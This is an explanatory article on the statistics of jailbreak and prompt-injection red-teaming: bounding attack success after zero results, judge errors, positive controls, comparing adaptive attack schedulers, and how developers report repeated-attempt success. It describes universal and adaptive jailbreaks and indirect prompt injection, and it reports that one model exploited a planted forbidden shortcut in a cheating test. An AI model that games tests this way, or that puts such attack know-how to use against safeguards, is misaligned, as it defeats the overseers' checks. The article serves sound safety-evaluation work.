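Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on every combination would have cost too much. In an earlier round of the same test, they found no universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but other searches have succeeded against both. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. The study's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that fixed methods for disguising requests almost always failed and that most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. These were successes on single requests, a lower standard than a universal jailbreak.

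The result for GPT-5.5 conflicts more directly with another team's finding. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The two teams may have faced different versions of the safeguards, and they also searched differently. The Institute's experts worked on one target, while the other team tried 1,500 fixed combinations.

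### Correlated tries and missed successes

The rule of three assumes independent tries. If a tester makes m tries with each prompt, and two tries with the same prompt have correlation ρ, a rough correction replaces n with

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a tester makes ten tries on each of 30 prompts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%, assuming the 300 tries are independent. If tries on the same prompt have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the 300 tries are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to 5.5%. If each prompt either always works or never does, ρ is 1 and the bound is 10%. The tester can't estimate ρ from data with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of responses.

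Judge errors weaken the bound further. If the judge detects only a share t of real successes, the bound becomes 3/(n × t). Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. At that miss rate, 300 recorded failures give a bound of 1.3%.

The effect on their 75% threshold is larger. If the judge makes these errors on every kind of attack, a combination has to work on about 98% of requests before the judge scores it at 75%. That probably overstates the problem, since 385 expert combinations reached the threshold on Grok 4.5, which suggests that the judge misses fewer of the clear successes. There is little evidence for the miss rate on the robust models. The human check included 200 random responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but attacks on these models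 had rarely succeeded in preliminary runs. A tester can make a null result easier to interpret by reporting the highest success rate that any combination reached, because a best score of 70% and a best score of 2% both count as "no universal jailbreak".

### Positive controls

A search may also find nothing because it is faulty. For example, an encoded prompt may reach the target garbled, or the attacker model may refuse to write prompts. To check for this, a tester can run the same search on a target known to be weak. If this positive control also produces no successes, the tester can conclude nothing about the original target from the null result.

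Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are positive controls in the FAR.AI test. If universal jailbreaks were as common on Claude Fable 5 as on Gemini, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random combinations would be less than one in ten million. The zeros therefore reflect a real difference between the models and are unlikely to come from a fault in the shared software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, contains a similar comparison in a test of whether models cheat. The testers gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, which shows that the test can detect cheating. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, but OpenAI warns that this does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere, because the test covers only two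 planted services.

A control on a very weak target shows only that the search works at all. The search may still be too crude for a stronger target. Targets of graded difficulty are more informative. A developer can create them by switching off one filter at a time in its own product, then record which of the resulting weaknesses the search finds.

### When an adaptive rule does no better than chance

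Suppose that an adaptive rule and uniform choice each break 50 of 100 behaviours. If the two rules were tested on separate samples of behaviours, the 95% interval for the difference between them is

0 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = ±13.9 percentage points.

This result can't exclude a gain of 13 points, which would be more than the roughly 11 points that Thompson sampling added by adapting to each model in Shukla and colleagues' study of 70 jailbreaks.

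Testing both rules on the same behaviours usually narrows the interval, because a behaviour that is hard for one rule tends to be hard for the other. In a paired test, only the behaviours on which the rules disagree matter. If b is the number that only the adaptive rule broke, c the number that only uniform choice broke, and n the total, the half-width of the interval is about

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

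| Behaviours on which the rules disagree, out of 100 | 95% interval when both break 50 |
|---|---|
| 50 (25 each way) | ±13.9 points |
| 20 (10 each way) | ±8.8 points |
| 6 (3 each way) | ±4.8 points |

Two schedulers had near-equal Success@5 on GPT-5.2. Both were tested on the same 100 behaviours, so the precision of that result depends on how many behaviours only one scheduler broke. If there were 50, which is what two unrelated schedulers would produce, pairing the results by behaviour would not make the comparison more precise.

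One run of each rule is rarely enough. A rule's result also depends on its random choices and on the order of the behaviours, which moved Thompson sampling's Success@5 by up to 8 points in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*. The remedy is to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. If five paired runs give differences of +4, −2, +3, 0 and +1 points in favour of the adaptive rule, the average is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +4.2. This interval applies only to further runs on the same behaviours. Five runs on 100 behaviours are not equivalent to a test on 500, because repeating the runs won't reveal whether the 100 are unusual.

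An interval that contains zero doesn't show that two rules are equally good. To claim equivalence, the tester has to set a margin in advance, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. By the usual test, the rules are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. In the example that interval runs from −1.1 to +3.5 points, so the data support equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. A tester who only wants to know whether adaptive choice is worth the extra effort just has to check that the upper end is below the smallest worthwhile gain.

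Showing that two rules are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both rules truly succeed on half of all behaviours, an unpaired test needs about 1,700 behaviours per rule to have an 80% chance of showing that their success rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. A paired test needs about 690 if the rules' outcomes differ on 20% of behaviours. HarmBench has 400 text behaviours, so most published comparisons are too small to show equivalence within 5 points.

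Even a precise null may mean either that the rule is poor or that the arms' success rates were too similar for it to learn anything useful. The spread of those rates helps to distinguish the two. A simulated control also helps, and it needs no calls to the target. If the rule can't beat uniform choice, given enough tries, in a simulation where one arm succeeds 40% of the time and the other 29 succeed 5% of the time, the fault is in the rule or its code.

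### A competition in which 3% of attempts broke every model

The same data can be reported as a low attack success rate or as a complete failure of defence. The best-known case is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the AI Security Institute and several developers. The primary account is *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping site. Many used prompt injection, in which text makes an agent break rules set by its operator. An indirect prompt injection hides that text in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page.

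Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Only 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model failed at least once in every scenario because there were so many attempts. The 968 pairings of model and scenario received an average of about 1,860 attempts each. With that many attempts, even a pairing with a success rate of 0.25% would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

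*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions instead of attempts. If this rate and the per-attempt rate count the same successes, sessions averaged between three and four attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%.

Later summaries changed the meaning of the numbers. A page by the AI Security Institute refers to 62,000 "vulnerabilities", although the figure is the number of successful attempts, many of which may have exploited the same weakness. Raconteur, a business publication, presents the competition as the institute's own evaluation of 22 models. It also describes the successes as more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, although the competition had 44 target behaviours.

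The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks for a benchmark called ART. A single attack from this set broke models on 20% to 60% of behaviours, whereas 3.4% of all attempts in the competition had succeeded. The two figures measure different things, but selection explains much of the gap. Selection also limits the rule of three, because a success rate measured on whatever participants tried does not apply to attacks chosen for strength.

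The success rate in a follow-up contest also depends on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes against 13 models after removing duplicates. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants formally submitted. The organisers also hid the models' names and varied their order between participants to keep people from all concentrating on the same model.

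### How developers and institutes report on released systems

Gray Swan now repeats the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Developers use attacks from these rounds in their system cards, which has made it more common to report attack success by number of attempts.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often 1,810 selected attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts they succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports refusal rates, with 95% intervals, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and a test in which the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. The jailbreak tests ran without the released product's filters, so the results apply to the model alone and not to the full system users would face.

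A model's results can look very different depending on how attempts are counted. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over single queries. If the remaining 0.21% were spread evenly over independent tries, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap to 8.5% must come from stronger attacks or from failures that cluster in certain scenarios. In an announcement about the same model, OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests. Readers can't use such an average to calculate the attack success rate over many attempts unless they know how the failures are distributed.

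Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses the same family of tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the card as reporting that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The card also reports a 20.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, seven points below the figure in OpenAI's card. The two developers may have used different rounds of attacks, settings or versions of the model. This discrepancy means a reader can't safely compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%.

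The same card contains a true zero for attacks on the model as a browser agent. None succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, the rule of three would put the failure rate for that set below 2.3%. A zero on one test may not carry over to another. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat lists an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts in a computer-use test, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 63% after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

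Other developers have disclosed less about repeated attempts. The table covers only prompt injection. Its last four rows rely on two VentureBeat comparisons, the first covering documents from 2026 and the second covering slightly older cards.

| Model | Success by number of attempts | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | After 1, 10 and 15 | Success rates, with the previous model for comparison |
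| Claude Opus 5 | After 1 and 15 | Success rates, with other developers' models for comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | After 1, 10 and 100, and after 1 and 200 for coding and computer use | Success rates |
| GPT-5.5 | None | One score on known attacks |
| GPT-5.2 | None | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 3 | None | Improvement over earlier models, without absolute rates |

A claim such as "more resistant than before" is the least informative of these, because it is true whether the attack success rate fell from 90% to 80% or from 2% to 1%.

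Some reports give effort in hours. VentureBeat notes that the original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outsiders. At about 12 hours each, the testers may mostly have rediscovered the same attacks. If 5,000 independent hours found nothing, the rule of three would still allow up to one success per 1,700 hours of the same kind of work. A different kind of work can do much better. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the AI Security Institute's automated search of February 2026 defeated classifier safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming.

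The AI Security Institute publishes few nulls of the first kind, because its testers keep breaking the systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead tracks how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a time that rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. In a December 2025 talk, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the time for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team later took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

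Single times like these are imprecise. If breaks came at a constant rate per hour, one break after six hours would be compatible with an average time to break anywhere from 1.6 to about 240 hours. The times also depend on what the testers asked for. Davies says his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because companies protect some subjects much more heavily than others. A system card that covers only the heavily protected subjects can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about the model as a whole.

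A null result is also stronger evidence when the testers had more access, because they can find weaknesses that outsiders would miss, provided that the released system is the one they tested. Anthropic let the British institute and its American counterpart test several versions of its classifiers before release, while the FAR.AI team used the same paid interfaces as any customer.

### A search that can end with "no"

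All the methods so far try a sample of attacks and draw conclusions about the rest. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025; MLSys 2026), Lin, Suri and colleagues define a narrower question that a search can in principle answer completely. For a fixed prompt, they ask whether the model can give any harmful response whose probability exceeds a threshold, and they call this the jailbreak oracle problem.

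The program Boa treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. It first draws ten ordinary responses. If none is harmful, it explores the tree, starting with the branches whose partial responses look most promising and dropping any branch that falls below the threshold. The search has three possible outcomes. "Sat" means it found a harmful response, which anyone can check. "Unsat" means it finished without finding one. "Timeout" means it reached the limit of ten minutes per prompt, so the result is inconclusive.

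The threshold for a response of n tokens is

τ(n) = ε × (expected probability of the first n tokens of a typical response).

The scaling is necessary because any exact sequence of words becomes less probable as it gets longer. In the main experiments ε is 10⁻⁴, which Lin and colleagues equate with jailbreaks that appear about once in 10,000 responses. The definition doesn't support that reading, because the threshold applies to each exact wording separately. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴ and a trillion differently worded harmful responses each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, none of them passes the threshold, but together they make up one response in 1,000. A developer who wants a strong negative result therefore needs both a completed search, which limits how probable any single harmful response can be, and repeated sampling, which limits the total probability of all harmful responses.

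Most searches did not finish. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Boa found harmful responses to 24.2% of the 128 prompts and timed out on 69.5%. For only eight prompts, or 6%, did the search finish without finding a harmful response. On the 70-billion-parameter version, Boa found harmful responses to 13.3% of prompts and timed out on 41.4%, so about 45% of searches finished without finding one. Counting every prompt without a discovered harmful response as safe would have raised the smaller model's share of safe prompts from 6% to 76%.

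The experiments also show how standard tests produce false nulls. Many studies use greedy decoding, which checks only one response to each jailbreak prompt. On Qwen 3, greedy decoding found harmful responses to 13.3% of the TAP prompts, while Boa found them for 46.9%. On the original requests, Boa's advantage over random sampling that processed the same number of tokens was smaller and varied by model. The discovery rate rose from 11.7% with random sampling to 24.2% with Boa on the smaller Llama 3.1, but only from 10.9% to 13.3% on the larger one, a difference of three prompts.

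An "Unsat" result applies only to the prompt, judge, threshold and sampling settings used in that search. On Llama 3.1, 30 of the 128 prompts yielded no harmful response with the default settings but did with other settings. The method also needs the target's token probabilities, so it suits developers and open-weight models. It can't establish whether any other prompt would work, which is what other automated jailbreak searches are meant to find out.

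### Results that don't get published

It is hard to know how many null results go unpublished, but leaving them out can make a useless method look effective. Suppose 20 groups each test a useless selection rule against uniform choice, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The chance that at least one group finds a significant advantage is 40%. If one group does and only that group publishes, the literature will report its success and omit the other 19 results.

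Selection also exaggerates real gains. With 100 behaviours per rule and success rates near 50%, an unpaired difference must reach about 14 points to be significant. If a rule truly adds 3 points, only about 6% of such studies will find a significant gain, and the measured gain in each of those will be more than four times the true gain.

Missing baselines are easier to spot than missing studies, and several of the adaptive searches described earlier lacked one or more of the random controls they needed. *Jailbreak Foundry* comes closer to an audit by reproducing published attacks, but this can reveal only errors in those attacks, not unreported attempts.

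Rando argued in a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts that too many jailbreak researchers are competing for slightly higher success rates, as researchers once did on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark. In his view, a typical paper shows that a variation on a known method gains 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. He wants researchers to attack systems that their makers claim are robust and to look for new kinds of weakness. He notes that researchers who evaluate robustness still use the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors.

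The statistics support him on one point. Many such papers may not have shown even a small improvement, because a 5-point gain on 100 behaviours is well within the ±14-point margin of error of an unpaired comparison.

The strongest reply Rando reports is that incremental work trains people and builds shared knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, but thinks the same effort would achieve more on other problems. The reply is stronger than he thinks when a tester has a fixed budget, because the tester needs to know which known attacks still work on which models, how far success rates carry over, and when random choice is good enough. Studies that answer these questions don't reveal new kinds of weakness, and many are replications or report null results. The case for such routine studies is therefore strongest when researchers match budgets, include a random baseline and publish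 whatever they find.

### What a null report should contain

A reader can interpret either kind of null result only if the report includes at least the following.

- The search space: which attacks and behaviours the tester could have drawn, how the tester chose among them, and whether the search could write new prompts or adapt to responses.
- The budget: calls to the target, attempts per behaviour and hours of human work, together with the version of the target, its filters and the tester's level of access.
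- The baseline: uniform choice on the same behaviours with the same budget, averaged over several random orders.
- A positive control: the same search on a target known to be weak, with its success rate. For an adaptive rule, this includes a set of arms with a known gap.
- The spread of the arms' success rates, compared with what chance would produce. If nothing worked on the main target, every rate there is zero, and the spread on the control target has to stand in for it.
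- An interval: the rule of three for zero successes, or a paired interval and a margin chosen in advance for a comparison of rules, with the number of independent prompts and runs behind it.
- The judge's errors: the share of real successes that it misses and the share of harmless responses that it flags, measured on responses from similar attacks. For a finding of no attacks, the misses matter most.

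A null result can be reported briefly, as in this invented example. A tester draws 300 pairs of template and behaviour at random from 30 templates and 200 behaviours, and sends each resulting prompt once to a product with its filters on. None succeeds, while the same 300 prompts succeed 41 times on an older model. The judge recognises 80 of 100 responses that people have labelled as harmful. The tester reports, with 95% confidence, that the success rate for prompts drawn this way is below about 1.3%, and makes no claim about prompts drawn in any other way.
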